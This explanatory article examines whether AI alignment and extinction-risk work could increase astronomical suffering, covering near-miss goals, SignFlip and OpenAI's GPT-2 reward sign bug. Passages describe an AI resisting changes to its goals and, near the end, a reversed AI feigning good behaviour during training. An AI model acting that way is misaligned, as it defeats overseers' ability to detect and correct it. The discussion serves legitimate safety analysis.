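# Whether AI alignment and extinction-risk reduction could increase suffering risks

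## What suffering risks are and the two claims in dispute

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale, far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. Writers on the subject are mostly concerned with the distant future, when people or machines from Earth might settle other planets and run huge numbers of conscious minds on computers. Some of these writers give priority to preventing suffering, and they have asked whether aligning AI with human values or preventing human extinction, two widely supported causes, could make astronomical suffering more likely.

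### Origin of the debate

The debate began with Brian Tomasik's essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, revised until 2019), in which he argued that settling space would probably increase total suffering, even with human values in control. In a later essay on the site Reducing Suffering, he asked what happens when an attempt to give an AI human values almost works. David Althaus had already explained that danger in 2014.

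Much of the work since then has come from one small research group, the Center on Long-Term Risk. It started in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute, according to EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry, and took its present name in March 2020, when Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) announced a focus on s-risks. Althaus and Lukas Gloor argued for treating these risks as a separate category in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), where a footnote credits Tomasik with essentially coining the term. Kaj Sotala and Gloor (2017) then argued in a journal article, *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, that an AI far more capable than humans could cause or prevent astronomical suffering. The group now works largely alongside mainstream AI safety researchers. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser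 2025* (2025) lists two main research agendas, one on how language models come to adopt malicious characters and one on ways of bargaining that would keep AI systems out of catastrophic conflict.

### Suffering risk, existential risk and alignment

Sotala and Gloor define an s-risk as a risk of suffering that vastly exceeds all suffering in Earth's history. They cite published estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could reach tens of millions of galaxies. With populations that large, the definition would be met even if only a tiny fraction lived in hellish conditions. In the earlier Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Althaus and Gloor instead required the suffering to be significant relative to all the future suffering that people can expect and can do something about. That definition is harder to meet if the future will be enormous anyway. Neither definition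 requires anyone to intend the harm. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* gives factory farming as a present-day example of mass suffering that nobody wants for its own sake, and the systematic cruelty of dictators as an example of deliberate harm.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's potential value. Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept, sorts such risks into four classes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013): extinction, permanent stagnation, a technologically mature future that is severely and irreversibly flawed, and the later ruin of a future that had started well.

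An existential catastrophe need not involve astronomical suffering. A pandemic that killed every human within a month, for example, would end all human prospects, but the suffering, though terrible, would stay within the range that has already occurred on Earth. Bostrom allows that some extinction scenarios may even be "relatively benign" on some theories of value, but he still counts them as existential catastrophes.

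Althaus and Gloor describe the reverse case, a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. Only one being in ten billion is unhappy, so this future achieves nearly all of its potential. Yet the unhappy beings outnumber the people alive today by about a million billion to one.

Writers disagree about how the two categories fit together. An entry on the discussion site LessWrong counts s-risks as existential risks, on the ground that they drastically curtail the potential of Earth-originating life, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also treats them as a special class of existential risk. This classification fits futures in which misery replaces flourishing, but not the future with 10³⁵ happy individuals and 10²⁵ unhappy ones, which falls short of its potential only in the weak sense that it would be even better if everyone were happy.

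Extinction-risk reduction means work that makes human extinction less likely, whatever the quality of the future that follows. It is narrower than existential-risk reduction, which in Bostrom's full sense also includes preventing dismal futures. People who build shelters against nuclear war, for example, are trying only to prevent extinction. Althaus and Gloor complained that people used "existential risk" and "risk of extinction" interchangeably, and the difference matters a good deal here.

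Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values its makers intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a similar definition as a common one, but notes that researchers use the word in several senses, some of them incompatible. Under this definition the makers' intentions need not be good, so an AI that faithfully served a cruel government would count as aligned. In these arguments, an unaligned AI is a powerful system whose goals have nothing to do with human values. The stock example is a machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips.

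### Downside-focused and upside-focused views

People who agree on all the facts about possible futures can still disagree about which ones to work on. Gloor calls a moral view downside-focused if in practice it prioritizes preventing very bad futures over creating very good ones, and upside-focused if it does the reverse. The classification depends partly on what a person believes about the world. For example, someone who considers happiness and suffering equally important is upside-focused if they think creating great happiness is easier than preventing great suffering.

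Several moral ideas support downside-focused views. Sotala and Gloor mention prioritarianism, the view that helping someone matters more the worse off they are. They also mention the intuition that making existing people happy is more important than creating new happy people, and the conviction that no amount of pleasure elsewhere can make up for torture.

Gloor explains the difference between the views with four imaginary futures, all of which last equally long.

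| Scenario | Where | What life is like |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Earth only | Today's mixture goes on, with extreme poverty, disease, factory farms and wild animals that mostly die young |
| Astronomical suffering | Across space | 90% of a vast population suffers at medium intensity and 10% strongly or unbearably, with little or no happiness |
| Small paradise | Earth only | Nobody suffers and everyone is always happy |
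| Astronomical paradise | Across many galaxies | The same as small paradise, for astronomically many beings |

On a downside-focused view, by far the largest gap in value is between astronomical suffering and the other three outcomes. On an upside-focused view, it is between astronomical paradise and the rest. Small paradise may not rank as especially good on this view, since it leaves nearly the whole universe unused. Gloor adds a flawed paradise, in which most beings are happy but 1% live in constant misery. Upside-focused people would place it close to astronomical paradise. Mildly downside-focused people would place it near business as usual, and strongly downside-focused people would move it well towards astronomical suffering.

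Gloor supposes that 10% of possible futures are business as usual and another 10% contain astronomical suffering. One project would turn every business-as-usual future into a paradise without suffering. Another would cut the share of astronomical-suffering futures from 10% to 9%, turning the difference into business as usual. Gloor gives no amounts of suffering, but suppose for illustration that business as usual contains 1 unit and astronomical suffering contains a million. The first project then removes 10% of 1 unit, or 0.1 units in expectation. The second removes 1% of 999,999 units, or about 10,000, which is 100,000 times as much. The second project prevents more suffering as long as astronomical suffering contains more than 11 times the suffering of business as usual, and by stipulation it contains vastly more.

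This arithmetic counts suffering alone. If the paradise is a small one, though, even a person who weighs happiness and suffering equally would choose the rival project, because the happiness of one planet is slight next to misery across space. The moral disagreement appears once the paradise is astronomical. Suppose it contains a million units of happiness. Creating it in 10% of futures then gains 100,000 units, which on an equal weighting is ten times what the rival project achieves. On a downside-focused view, that happiness counts for too little to reverse the ranking. (How heavily suffering must weigh for this depends on the odds of each kind of future.)

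Gloor picked the percentages for illustration. He thinks the world is unlikely to stay as it is for very long, and he expects futures as bad as the astronomical-suffering scenario to be very rare.

### Expected suffering

Rarity does not settle the matter, because these writers reason in terms of expected suffering. To calculate it, one multiplies the probability *p* of each possible outcome by the amount of suffering *s* in it, and adds up the results:

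expected suffering = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*s*ₙ

A very improbable outcome can account for most of the expected total if its *s* is large enough. In the essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain about a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An outcome with all the physically possible suffering would then double the expected total if its probability were one in a million. If its probability were one in ten thousand, it would contribute a hundred times as much as everything else combined.

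Upside-focused writers reason the same way about lost happiness. Bostrom estimates that Earth alone could support at least 10¹⁶ future human lives, which would make cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point worth at least a hundred million lives. Both calculations are weak because nobody can measure a one-in-a-million probability for an event without precedent, and a guess that is ten times too high makes the answer ten times too large. Bostrom replies that a risk does not become negligible just because its probability is hard to quantify.

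Althaus and Gloor also argue for taking improbable outcomes seriously because astronomical suffering could come about in many ways, and only one has to happen. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each give a combined chance of nearly 10%, and psychologists have found that people tend to underestimate such combined probabilities. The same reasoning applies to happiness, however. They concede in a footnote that many of the processes they fear could also create happy minds by accident.

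### The two claims

The alignment claim is that alignment work replaces some failures with worse ones. A paperclip maximizer has no use for conscious creatures except to make paperclips. As designers bring an AI's goals closer to human values, they raise the chance of narrowly missing those values, which Tomasik calls a near miss. He finds it plausible that many of the resulting systems would cause much more suffering than a paperclip maximizer, because some would create large numbers of creatures similar to those that humans sympathize with, in conditions no one had wanted. Gloor adds a related danger, in which a hostile AI, facing one that does share human values, threatens to bring about whatever those values condemn. The alignment claim is about which failures are worse, so it does not imply that successful alignment is bad.

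The survival claim is that human survival makes space settlement more likely, and vast suffering with it. If no one ever leaves Earth, the suffering that humans cause stays on one planet. Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets over the possible futures. A tiny portion of the tickets win a utopia, others win great happiness mixed with serious suffering, and some bring suffering on an unprecedented scale. Tomasik estimated a probability of about 70% that space settlement would cause more suffering than it reduces. He did not count happiness and other positive values, which he agrees settlement would plausibly increase.

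A person can accept either claim and reject the other. Someone who finds near misses far-fetched may still worry about what a spacefaring humanity would do to animals or digital minds. The claims also involve different disasters. If a nuclear war killed everyone, probably nothing from Earth would settle space, but an unaligned AI that killed everyone might settle space itself. Preventing extinction by AI therefore makes settlement more likely by much less than preventing extinction by nuclear war does.

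Each claim also comes in three strengths, which readers can easily run together.

| Strength | Alignment work | Extinction-risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful route exists | Some attempts at alignment could end in more suffering than no attempt | Some surviving civilizations could spread suffering through space |
| The work raises expected suffering overall | Near misses and threats add more suffering than alignment prevents | Survivors add more suffering than they prevent |
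| People should oppose the work | Those who want less suffering should try to stop or slow it | Those who want less suffering should try to stop or slow it |

We can infer little about the overall effect from evidence that a harmful route exists. Probabilities must add up to one, so work that makes one outcome more likely makes others less likely. In another invented example, the chances without alignment work are 50% for an unaligned AI, 1% for a near miss and 49% for an aligned AI, and these outcomes involve 100, 1,000 and 1 units of suffering respectively. The expected total is about 60 units. If alignment work changes the chances to 30%, 2% and 68%, the risk of a near miss doubles, but the expected total falls to about 51. If a near miss involves 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the same work raises the expected total from about 150 to 231. The harmful route exists in both cases, but whether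 alignment work increases expected suffering depends on how bad a near miss is.

Even if something increases expected suffering, whether to oppose it also depends on what other people value, how they would respond, and whether a less hostile approach would prevent more suffering. Tomasik does not reach that question for alignment, because he has no firm opinion on whether near-miss systems carry more total suffering risk than paperclip maximizers or fully aligned AI. He goes further on survival, giving a 70% chance that space settlement would increase suffering, though expected suffering also depends on how large the increase or decrease would be. He still rejects opposition, because he thinks a fight would have very little chance of success and would turn the public against the cause. He thinks people who share his priorities should instead let others pursue their plans for space in exchange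 for stronger safeguards against suffering.

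## How an AI with almost the right goals could cause suffering

The claim that alignment work could increase suffering depends largely on what happens when designers nearly succeed. In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik defines a near-miss catastrophe as a case in which one agent tries to give another a goal, the goal changes slightly on the way, and the outcome is worse than if the first agent had never tried. The agents can be people or machines. In AI, a near miss is an attempt at alignment that gets an AI's goals almost right but leads to a worse outcome than making no attempt.

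In an AI near miss, the designers almost succeed in giving the AI the right goals, but they fail and great harm follows. Safety engineers use the term in nearly the opposite sense, for an incident in a factory or at an airport that caused no injury or damage but easily could have.

An AI's goal can be almost right even when the outcome is far from right. One wrong term in a long specification could determine what an AI builds across many galaxies, though most small errors would probably do less damage. For example, an AI that gave people everything they value except good music would be disappointing, but still far better than no attempt at alignment. Gloor expects the vast majority of flawed attempts to produce no more suffering than a typical unaligned AI. Tomasik sometimes uses "near miss" more loosely, for any almost-right goal, whatever the outcome.

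### Why the errors would fall on minds

Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering. A paperclip maximizer with a slightly wrong idea of a paperclip would make defective paperclips. But people value conscious life, so an AI with roughly human values would probably create minds, look after them or design worlds for them, and a slight error in its idea of a good life would make those lives bad. The guide from the Center on Long-Term Risk explains that nearly successful training makes suffering highly relevant to an AI's decisions, while most other failures leave the AI indifferent to it. Even if only a tiny fraction of lives went wrong, a population spread across space would include an astronomical number of miserable beings.

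This premise holds only for some kinds of AI. A system that runs a power grid or searches for new drugs has little reason to create minds, even if its goals are slightly wrong. Developers train today's language models mainly to carry out tasks for users, not to fill space with whatever people value. The argument applies only to an AI with an open-ended goal, enormous resources and no one able to correct it. According to the guide, correction might fail because an AI judges any proposed change to its goals by the goals it already has, so it will usually try to keep them. The largest numbers also depend on digital minds being capable of suffering, which philosophers dispute.

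### Minds that are almost happy

Tomasik's main example, apart from an AI whose goals are reversed, is a scenario he calls MisconfiguredMinds. People ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible in all the space it can reach. The AI tries, but it interprets "happy" slightly wrongly and builds somewhat abnormal brains. It fills the cosmos with creatures that suffer from severe mental illness, including depression, anxiety and schizophrenia.

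A little notation shows how a small error could have such a large effect. Suppose a mind of design *m* has true welfare *h*(*m*) and costs *c*(*m*) to run, and the AI estimates its welfare as *g*(*m*). An AI with resources *R* gets the highest total score by choosing the design with the largest *g*(*m*)/*c*(*m*) and making *R*/*c*(*m*) copies. The true total is then

total welfare = *R* × *h*(*m*)/*c*(*m*)

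If *h*(*m*) is negative for the chosen design, every additional galaxy adds suffering. The AI could choose such a design even if its estimates are accurate for every human who has ever lived and for almost all other possible minds. A search for the highest score favours designs that the AI overrates, so one bad estimate among a million good ones could determine which design it chooses.

An AI could learn a slightly wrong goal from how people judge happiness. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imaginary company, OpenMind, that develops AI from a digital copy of a human brain called Emma. The company could monitor Emma for states that correspond to pain in humans and block them. But its incentive is to prevent Emma from appearing to suffer, which is easier than preventing her from suffering. An AI that learned about happiness from the resulting records might build minds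 that seem content but are not.

Making the AI more intelligent would not necessarily fix the mistake. Tomasik assumes that a very capable AI would eventually understand what its makers meant by "happy", but it would act on that knowledge only if its goal were to do what they meant.

Some errors about the good life would involve no suffering. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* quotes a thought experiment by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza about a conscious probe that flies into the sun. Its designers gave it values that make the mission immensely pleasurable, and it believes it chose the mission freely. Many people would find a universe of such probes appalling, but it would not be a suffering risk.

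### Minds that the definition leaves out

An AI could also be right about human happiness but wrong about who else can suffer. Gloor worries that people will build a definition of suffering into an AI before they have thought enough about unfamiliar minds, such as digital minds about as complex as insects. If the definition excludes these minds and the AI then protects its goals from change, the omission will last for a very long time.

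Sotala and Gloor describe how this could cause suffering on a large scale. An AI that values only humans, or only minds sufficiently like theirs, has no reason to protect the programs that do its work or the creatures in its simulations. In today's computer games, one player may kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents. If characters in future games could feel, a popular game might have far more victims than players. Gloor adds that animals could suffer in nature simulations that people run for their beauty.

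An AI with random goals would also ignore such minds. Gloor thinks an aligned AI is more likely to create minds whose suffering it overlooks, because humans value conscious life, or at least activities that tend to involve it. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) describes a nearer version of the problem, in which people could one day use more AI systems than animals, and increase their numbers faster, without recognizing that some can be harmed.

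Gloor says that ignoring insect-like digital minds may or may not be reasonable, and the answer depends on unresolved questions about consciousness. Designers could leave the question open by having the AI learn and refine human values over time instead of following a fixed definition. But the AI might then learn the wrong things from history. Sotala and Gloor note that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams, which they considered worse than the pain.

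### Makers with bad values

An AI that does exactly what its makers want could still cause suffering. Cruel makers could use it to torment people, and vengeful makers could use it to punish their enemies without end. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, sadism tends to occur together with psychopathy, narcissism and a talent for manipulation, so people who enjoy causing pain may be unusually good at gaining power. Few people want everyone to suffer, but many believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence requires. The long history of this belief suggests, according to the guide, that it could last. Tomasik gives the example of believers who regard eternal torture as just punishment for following the wrong religion.

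An AI's makers could also do great harm through indifference. Sotala and Gloor imagine well-meaning makers who give every living person a planet or a galaxy and set no rules for what happens there. With billions of owners, some would almost certainly use theirs for cruelty.

Even kind makers might accept a great deal of suffering in exchange for happiness. Magnus Vinding (2018), in *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering*, considers a rule that allows one day of the worst suffering for every ten years of sublime happiness. If 10³⁰ beings lived for a hundred years each, the rule would permit more than 10²⁸ years of the worst suffering. Requiring 10¹⁵ times as much happiness would still permit over 10 trillion years of such suffering.

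These cases are near misses only in a loose sense. The AI has the goal its makers intended, so by the definition of alignment, nothing has gone wrong. Its goal differs only from what humanity as a whole would want, or what the makers themselves would want if they were wiser. More accurate alignment methods could prevent misconfigured minds, but they would give a cruel maker a more dependable tool, so these cases need a different remedy.

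### How much suffering each route could cause

The damage depends on whether the AI aims at suffering or causes it incidentally, how intense and concentrated the suffering is, and whether the AI's other values limit it.

| Route | Is suffering the aim? | Likely density | What the AI's good values could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds that are almost happy | No | Moderate: mental illness, probably not torture | The worst agony, if the AI can still recognize it |
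| Minds left out of the definition | No | Anything from mild to extreme | Very little, since the values do not cover these minds |
| Cruel or vengeful makers | Yes | Possibly near the physical maximum | Suffering among people the makers favour |
| Indifferent makers | No | Whatever the cheapest method involves, or whatever private owners choose | Only harms the makers thought to forbid |

Tomasik expects suffering in MisconfiguredMinds to be far less dense than it would be if an AI were trying to produce it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide lists an AI with a flawed idea of happiness among the causes of deliberate harm, because such an AI might intentionally maximize the number of minds in a miserable state. The two accounts are closer than they appear, since the AI creates the minds on purpose but their misery is incidental. But if the AI mistook agitation for joy, it would build the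 most agitated minds it could, and it would matter little to those minds whether their suffering was intended.

Lower density does not guarantee a lower total. Suppose, for illustration, that torture involves a thousand times as much suffering as depression for the same computing power. An AI that spent half its resources on depressed minds would then cause five times as much suffering as one that spent a ten-thousandth of them on torture. (Someone who believes that no amount of milder pain adds up to torture would still consider the second AI worse.)

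Tomasik suggests that the AI in MisconfiguredMinds may have absorbed enough of human values to avoid creating the worst experiences, such as being eaten alive or tortured. A paperclip maximizer would simulate those experiences if doing so helped it make paperclips. He also notes that an AI with a distorted idea of consciousness might create far fewer conscious beings than its makers wanted, and so perhaps less suffering.

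His first suggestion is plausible when the error is confined to one part of the AI's values. Torture is easier to recognize than quiet despair, and people agree much more that torture is wrong than they do about what happiness is. But an AI that misunderstood happiness because it relied on outward signs might misjudge agony for the same reason. Its aversion to torture would also not protect creatures whose feelings it did not count.

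### When promoting a value backfires

If an AI is going to make mistakes about the things it values, as in a near miss, persuading people to value something more could make the future worse by the standard of that value.

Tomasik applies this to concern for animals. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so if the computing power needed to simulate a brain is proportional to its number of neurons, an AI could simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. Many animal advocates think a cow matters more than one twenty-eighth as much as a person. By their standards, a universe of misconfigured cows would contain more suffering than a universe of misconfigured humans. If the advocates had persuaded no one, the AI might never have created the cows. Someone who cared only about preventing suffering would also avoid the problem, because they would not ask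 for a universe full of happy minds.

He also gives two examples from human life. In the first, an invented one, Anthony promotes compassion for other creatures because he wants people to protect animals and the environment. He persuades Briana, who then notices how much misery there is in the wild and campaigns to shrink wild habitats. Anthony is horrified, because by his values it would have been better if she had taken up stamp collecting.

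In the second example, which is real, some Buddhists free captive animals as an act of mercy. The custom once rescued doomed animals on the spur of the moment, but it has become a business. Traders trap animals for people to buy and release, often keep them in appalling conditions, and often trap them again afterwards. Buddhist organizations have ordered birds in bulk while hunters waited to recapture them. People pay for this because they care about animals.

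Both examples show that concern for others can do harm that indifference would not, but neither closely resembles an AI with a faulty goal. Briana understands compassion but draws a different conclusion from it, and someone who cares only about suffering might think she is right and Anthony is wrong. Vinding quotes Tomasik making the opposite complaint, that most people who care about wild animals want to preserve habitats because they do not think enough about the suffering there. The story shows that "compassion for animals" is too vague to settle what should happen to a forest, which is a problem for anyone writing goals for an AI. The mercy releases go wrong because buyers who want the birds to be free create a market for trapping them.

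The examples are even weaker evidence of how often such reversals happen or how bad they could get. Tomasik presumes that concern for animals prevents more suffering than it causes in today's world. People can also notice a cruel custom and campaign against it, and he thinks basic instincts shared by nearly all humans rule out the most extreme changes in values. An AI might have no such instincts, and if it controlled everything, there might be nobody left to object. Tomasik does draw a useful lesson from the human cases, that near misses do not require a single all-powerful AI and could also occur in a world where many people and machines pass goals to one another.

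Spreading concern for more kinds of beings makes an AI less likely to leave them out, but it could also lead an AI to create more of them, some with miserable lives. Vinding still expects spreading this concern to do more good than harm. He considers it less reliable than persuading people to give more weight to suffering, and recommends doing both.

### Alignment with present values

*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, by Jonathan Leighton and David Veldran (2026), applies these worries to ordinary human values. It divides the ways AI could cause suffering into human misuse, misaligned AI beyond human control, and uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values. Leighton and Veldran think people have largely overlooked the last category. They write that aligning powerful AI with society's present values and practices "would not amount to genuine moral alignment" and could make today's blind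 spots permanent. Leighton runs the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering, which campaigns for governments to give such suffering more attention.

Some of the outcomes they list resemble the routes above. An AI might pursue a measure of success that leaves suffering out, reproduce lives with severe chronic suffering, or create digital minds that suffer as a by-product of other work. Other outcomes involve extending the way animals are treated now. In another, nothing gets worse, but the AI preserves the status quo and prevents further progress against suffering.

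80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice, points out that past societies failed to recognize their own atrocities. It argues that it would be suspicious if atrocities had occurred throughout history and then stopped thirty years ago. Present values therefore probably contain serious errors, though this argument does not identify which values are wrong. Tomasik thinks it plausible that human values will keep improving for at least the next few decades. If so, locking in present values would mean giving up those improvements.

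How far an AI would preserve practices that cause suffering depends on what its designers align it with. If it copies what people do, it will copy practices that many of them already regret. If it follows what people would approve of after long reflection, it might correct some of their mistakes. The danger is greatest when an AI adopts present values and makes them permanent, because people could then no longer correct it if they changed their minds.

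Leighton and Veldran want policymakers and developers to prioritize preventing suffering, assess how AI systems affect suffering, keep AI under responsible human control, and cooperate internationally based on compassionate values. *The case for suffering-focused AI governance* similarly proposes a field of AI governance concerned with suffering, but notes that AI could also reduce suffering substantially.

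*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) shares the worry about freezing present morality, but recommends governing power and resources instead of writing moral rules into AI. It uses the COVID-19 pandemic to show how quickly a society's moral judgments can change, and argues that any fixed choice of morality for an AI would treat the views of one time and place as universal. Leighton and Veldran also want governance, but they want it to favour preventing suffering. Someone who doubts that any one morality should be made permanent could still support their call for human control, since it leaves room for correction. But if the people in control were cruel or indifferent, the problem of makers with bad values would return.

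## Sign errors that reverse an AI's goal, and designs meant to prevent them

The most extreme near miss in Tomasik's essay on Reducing Suffering is a scenario he calls SignFlip. People build an AI to maximize V, a function that perfectly represents human values and gives every possible future a score. Then a cosmic ray flips the bit that stores a plus or minus sign, and the AI maximizes −V, which is the same as minimizing V. It fills every galaxy it can reach with torment, death and everything else that humans consider evil.

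A sign flip is an error that makes an AI minimize what its makers meant it to maximize. The better the AI understands human values, the worse the result. An AI with an accurate idea of what people want would produce the future they dread most, whereas one with a crude idea might produce something merely ugly or pointless. Tomasik gives the example of insects, which most people do not care about. If campaigners persuaded humanity to care about them, a sign-flipped AI would be more likely to create astronomical numbers of tormented ants and cockroaches.

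Tomasik calls SignFlip a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory can protect computers against sign flips caused by cosmic rays. He worries slightly more about human mistakes, such as the missing minus signs he remembers from college physics problems. To catch these, separate teams could each specify the AI's goal and compare results.

He also describes a real reversal. In 2016 John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received a fraudulent email that appeared to come from Google. An aide asked the campaign's IT staff about it, and Charles Delavan replied that it was "legitimate" and that Podesta should change his password immediately. Delavan later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". His reply led the aide to click on the email, and the attackers got into the account. Either a correct reply or an unintelligible one would have prevented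 this.

### The one-in-a-million calculation

Tomasik uses SignFlip to ask whether people who oppose suffering should want an AI to share their concern. Let 1 stand for all the suffering that is physically possible, of which, on his assumption, the future will by default contain a millionth. An AI that opposes suffering can prevent at most this millionth. If its goal flips, it causes the full amount. With a probability *p* of a flip, and assuming that the AI otherwise prevents all suffering, the comparison is

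expected suffering with the concern = (1 − *p*) × 0 + *p* × 1 = *p*

expected suffering without the concern = 0.000001

Giving the AI this concern therefore does more harm than good if the probability of a flip is above one in a million. At one in a hundred thousand, it would multiply expected suffering by ten.

The result depends on wanting to minimize something that is already rare. Someone who wants to maximize something rare would lose much less from a flip. Most futures contain very few of the paperclips that could exist, so a paperclip maximizer with a reversed goal would destroy only those few. A person who weighs happiness and suffering equally is somewhere in between. If the best future is worth 1, the worst is worth −1 and the default is close to 0, then an AI that will produce either the best or the worst future has a higher expected value than the default as long as the chance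 of a flip is below about 50%. The one-in-a-million threshold applies only to people who count suffering alone, or nearly alone.

Even for them, the threshold depends on numbers nobody knows. If the default future contained a thousandth of all possible suffering, the threshold would be one in a thousand. If the AI's concern prevented only a tenth of the default suffering, the threshold would fall to about one in ten million.

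The calculation also assumes that an AI without the added concern would be no danger if its goal flipped. Tomasik himself gives a reason to doubt this. Strict negative utilitarianism counts only suffering, while classical utilitarianism also counts happiness, but the worst future under both is one with as much suffering as possible. Reversing either goal would lead to that future. Ordinary human values also condemn torture, so an AI that held them would probably produce a great deal of it after a flip, even without an added concern for suffering.

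Suppose that an AI without the added concern would, after a flip, cause a share *q* of all possible suffering. If both AIs are equally likely to flip, the concern increases expected suffering only when

*p* × (1 − *q*) > (1 − *p*) × 0.000001

The threshold is still about one in a million if *q* is 0, but it rises to about one in a hundred thousand if *q* is 0.9 and about one in ten thousand if *q* is 0.99. If *q* is 1, the concern is not harmful however likely a flip is. Adding concern for suffering to an AI that already holds broad human values may therefore change little. The calculation matters more when choosing between an AI with human values and one with unrelated goals. It also matters when deciding whether to add concern for creatures that most people ignore, since a reversed AI might otherwise ignore them too.

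Tomasik points out that a third view, "positive utilitarianism", would be safer in SignFlip. It counts only happiness, so an AI with this goal would only eliminate happiness if the goal flipped. He jokes that this may be the only good argument for the view. The same view would be dangerous in MisconfiguredMinds, where an AI fills space with minds that it wrongly believes to be happy.

The probability *p* is also much smaller than the chance that somebody makes a sign error. The error must reverse the AI's whole goal and go unnoticed, and the AI must represent human values well and be powerful enough to take control. Suppose, for illustration, that a sign error reverses the whole goal of one powerful AI in a hundred, that one in a hundred of these errors goes unnoticed until it is too late, and that one AI in a hundred represents human values well enough for the reversal to produce torment.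 If these chances are independent, *p* is one in a million.

Tomasik draws no firm conclusion from the calculation. He suspects that concern for suffering does a lot of good among people who can study such questions, and that wider public concern helps produce more of them. He is less sure that anyone should try to specify this concern explicitly in an AI.

### The sign error in GPT-2

A sign error of this kind occurred at OpenAI while researchers were training versions of GPT-2, an early language model, to write in a style that people liked (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). In one task, the model continued a short book excerpt for 24 tokens, roughly a sentence. Human labelers compared four continuations at a time and picked the most positive and happy one. The researchers used these choices to train a second model, the reward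 model, to predict which text the labelers would prefer. They then trained GPT-2 to get high scores from the reward model.

A model that pursues such a score without limit soon stops writing normal English. In one test without any limit, it produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty whenever the model strayed too far from its original way of writing:

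*R* = *r* − *β* × log(*π*/*ρ*)

Here *r* is the reward model's score for a continuation, *π* is the probability that the model being trained assigns to it, *ρ* is the probability that the original model assigned to it, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty.

Someone reorganizing the code introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The description suggests that the penalty's sign flipped twice. Flipping the whole formula gives −*r* + *β* × log(*π*/*ρ*), which rewards the model for abandoning normal language. Flipping the penalty again gives −*r* − *β* × log(*π*/*ρ*), which trains the model to produce the text that the labelers would like least while still writing fluently.

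The labelers were told to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its tone was positive. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested a safeguard like Toyota's Andon cord, which factory workers pull to stop the production line. It would have let any labeler who saw something wrong stop the training.

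Ziegler and colleagues called the output "maximally bad", but it was bad only by the standard in the labelers' instructions. The model's measure of good writing was also crude. Two labelers choosing among the same four continuations agreed only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. The model could only write text, so the mistake wasted little more than a training run.

The incident does show that a bug can reverse an AI's goal without damaging the abilities the AI uses to pursue it. It also shows how instructions to labelers can affect what a reversed system does, since the model produced what the researchers had told the labelers to rate lowest.

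### Whether developers would notice a reversed goal

In 2020 Anirandis, a user of the discussion site LessWrong, raised the GPT-2 incident in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*. A hyperexistential catastrophe is an AI outcome worse than everyone dying quickly and the universe filling with paperclips. Anirandis asked whether people could still consider such a catastrophe extremely unlikely after a leading laboratory made this kind of mistake.

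One participant replied that a sign error would produce the worst future for humans only if everything else about the AI were almost perfect. If the AI had a wrong description of human values, minimizing it would not produce that future, and the AI would probably use people as fuel and building material. GPT-2 was far from perfect in this sense. The same participant expected that reversing the reward of a future system that writes computer programs would make it write useless code.

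Another participant estimated a chance of less than one in a million that an AI trained from scratch on the opposite of its intended goal would kill everyone before anybody noticed. Most likely the AI would fail to learn anything, as had happened the many times this participant had made the same mistake. The participant found disaster more plausible if programmers inserted a goal into an already very capable AI that took the goal literally, but seriously doubted that anyone would build AI that way.

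These replies persuaded Anirandis to lower a rough guess of 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 30,000. A third participant thought even a one-in-a-million chance was too high for something so terrible, and that an extra hour of checking the code could have prevented OpenAI's bug. The participant who had given the low estimate replied that warning researchers about sign errors would mainly convince them that people who worry about AI are crazy.

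A probability of 1 in 30,000 is about 33 times Tomasik's threshold, so on his simple calculation, concern for suffering would be harmful at that probability. But the numbers in the thread were guesses, and his threshold depends on an assumed amount of suffering. The participants also sometimes estimated different events, and an AI that kills everyone because of a bug would not necessarily cause astronomical suffering.

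The argument about an AI that starts with no knowledge is less reassuring today, because developers first train a language model to predict text, which gives it most of its knowledge and many of its skills, and then train it to behave as they want. The GPT-2 bug occurred during this second stage, when the model could already write fluent English. A similar error now would affect a far more capable system, although the model would still learn its new behaviour gradually rather than receiving a finished goal all at once.

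Anirandis also asked whether a reversed AI might pretend to be well behaved during training and turn on people later. The answer in the thread was that this was unlikely because an AI needs time to learn to deceive. In a later comment, Anirandis credited Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, with the view that such an error would survive training only if the system were already intelligent enough to think about hiding it. Modern language models can plan and mislead before the second stage begins, so this answer is less reassuring than it was in 2020. However, developers now test their models heavily, and a model that openly did the opposite of what they wanted would fail the first test.

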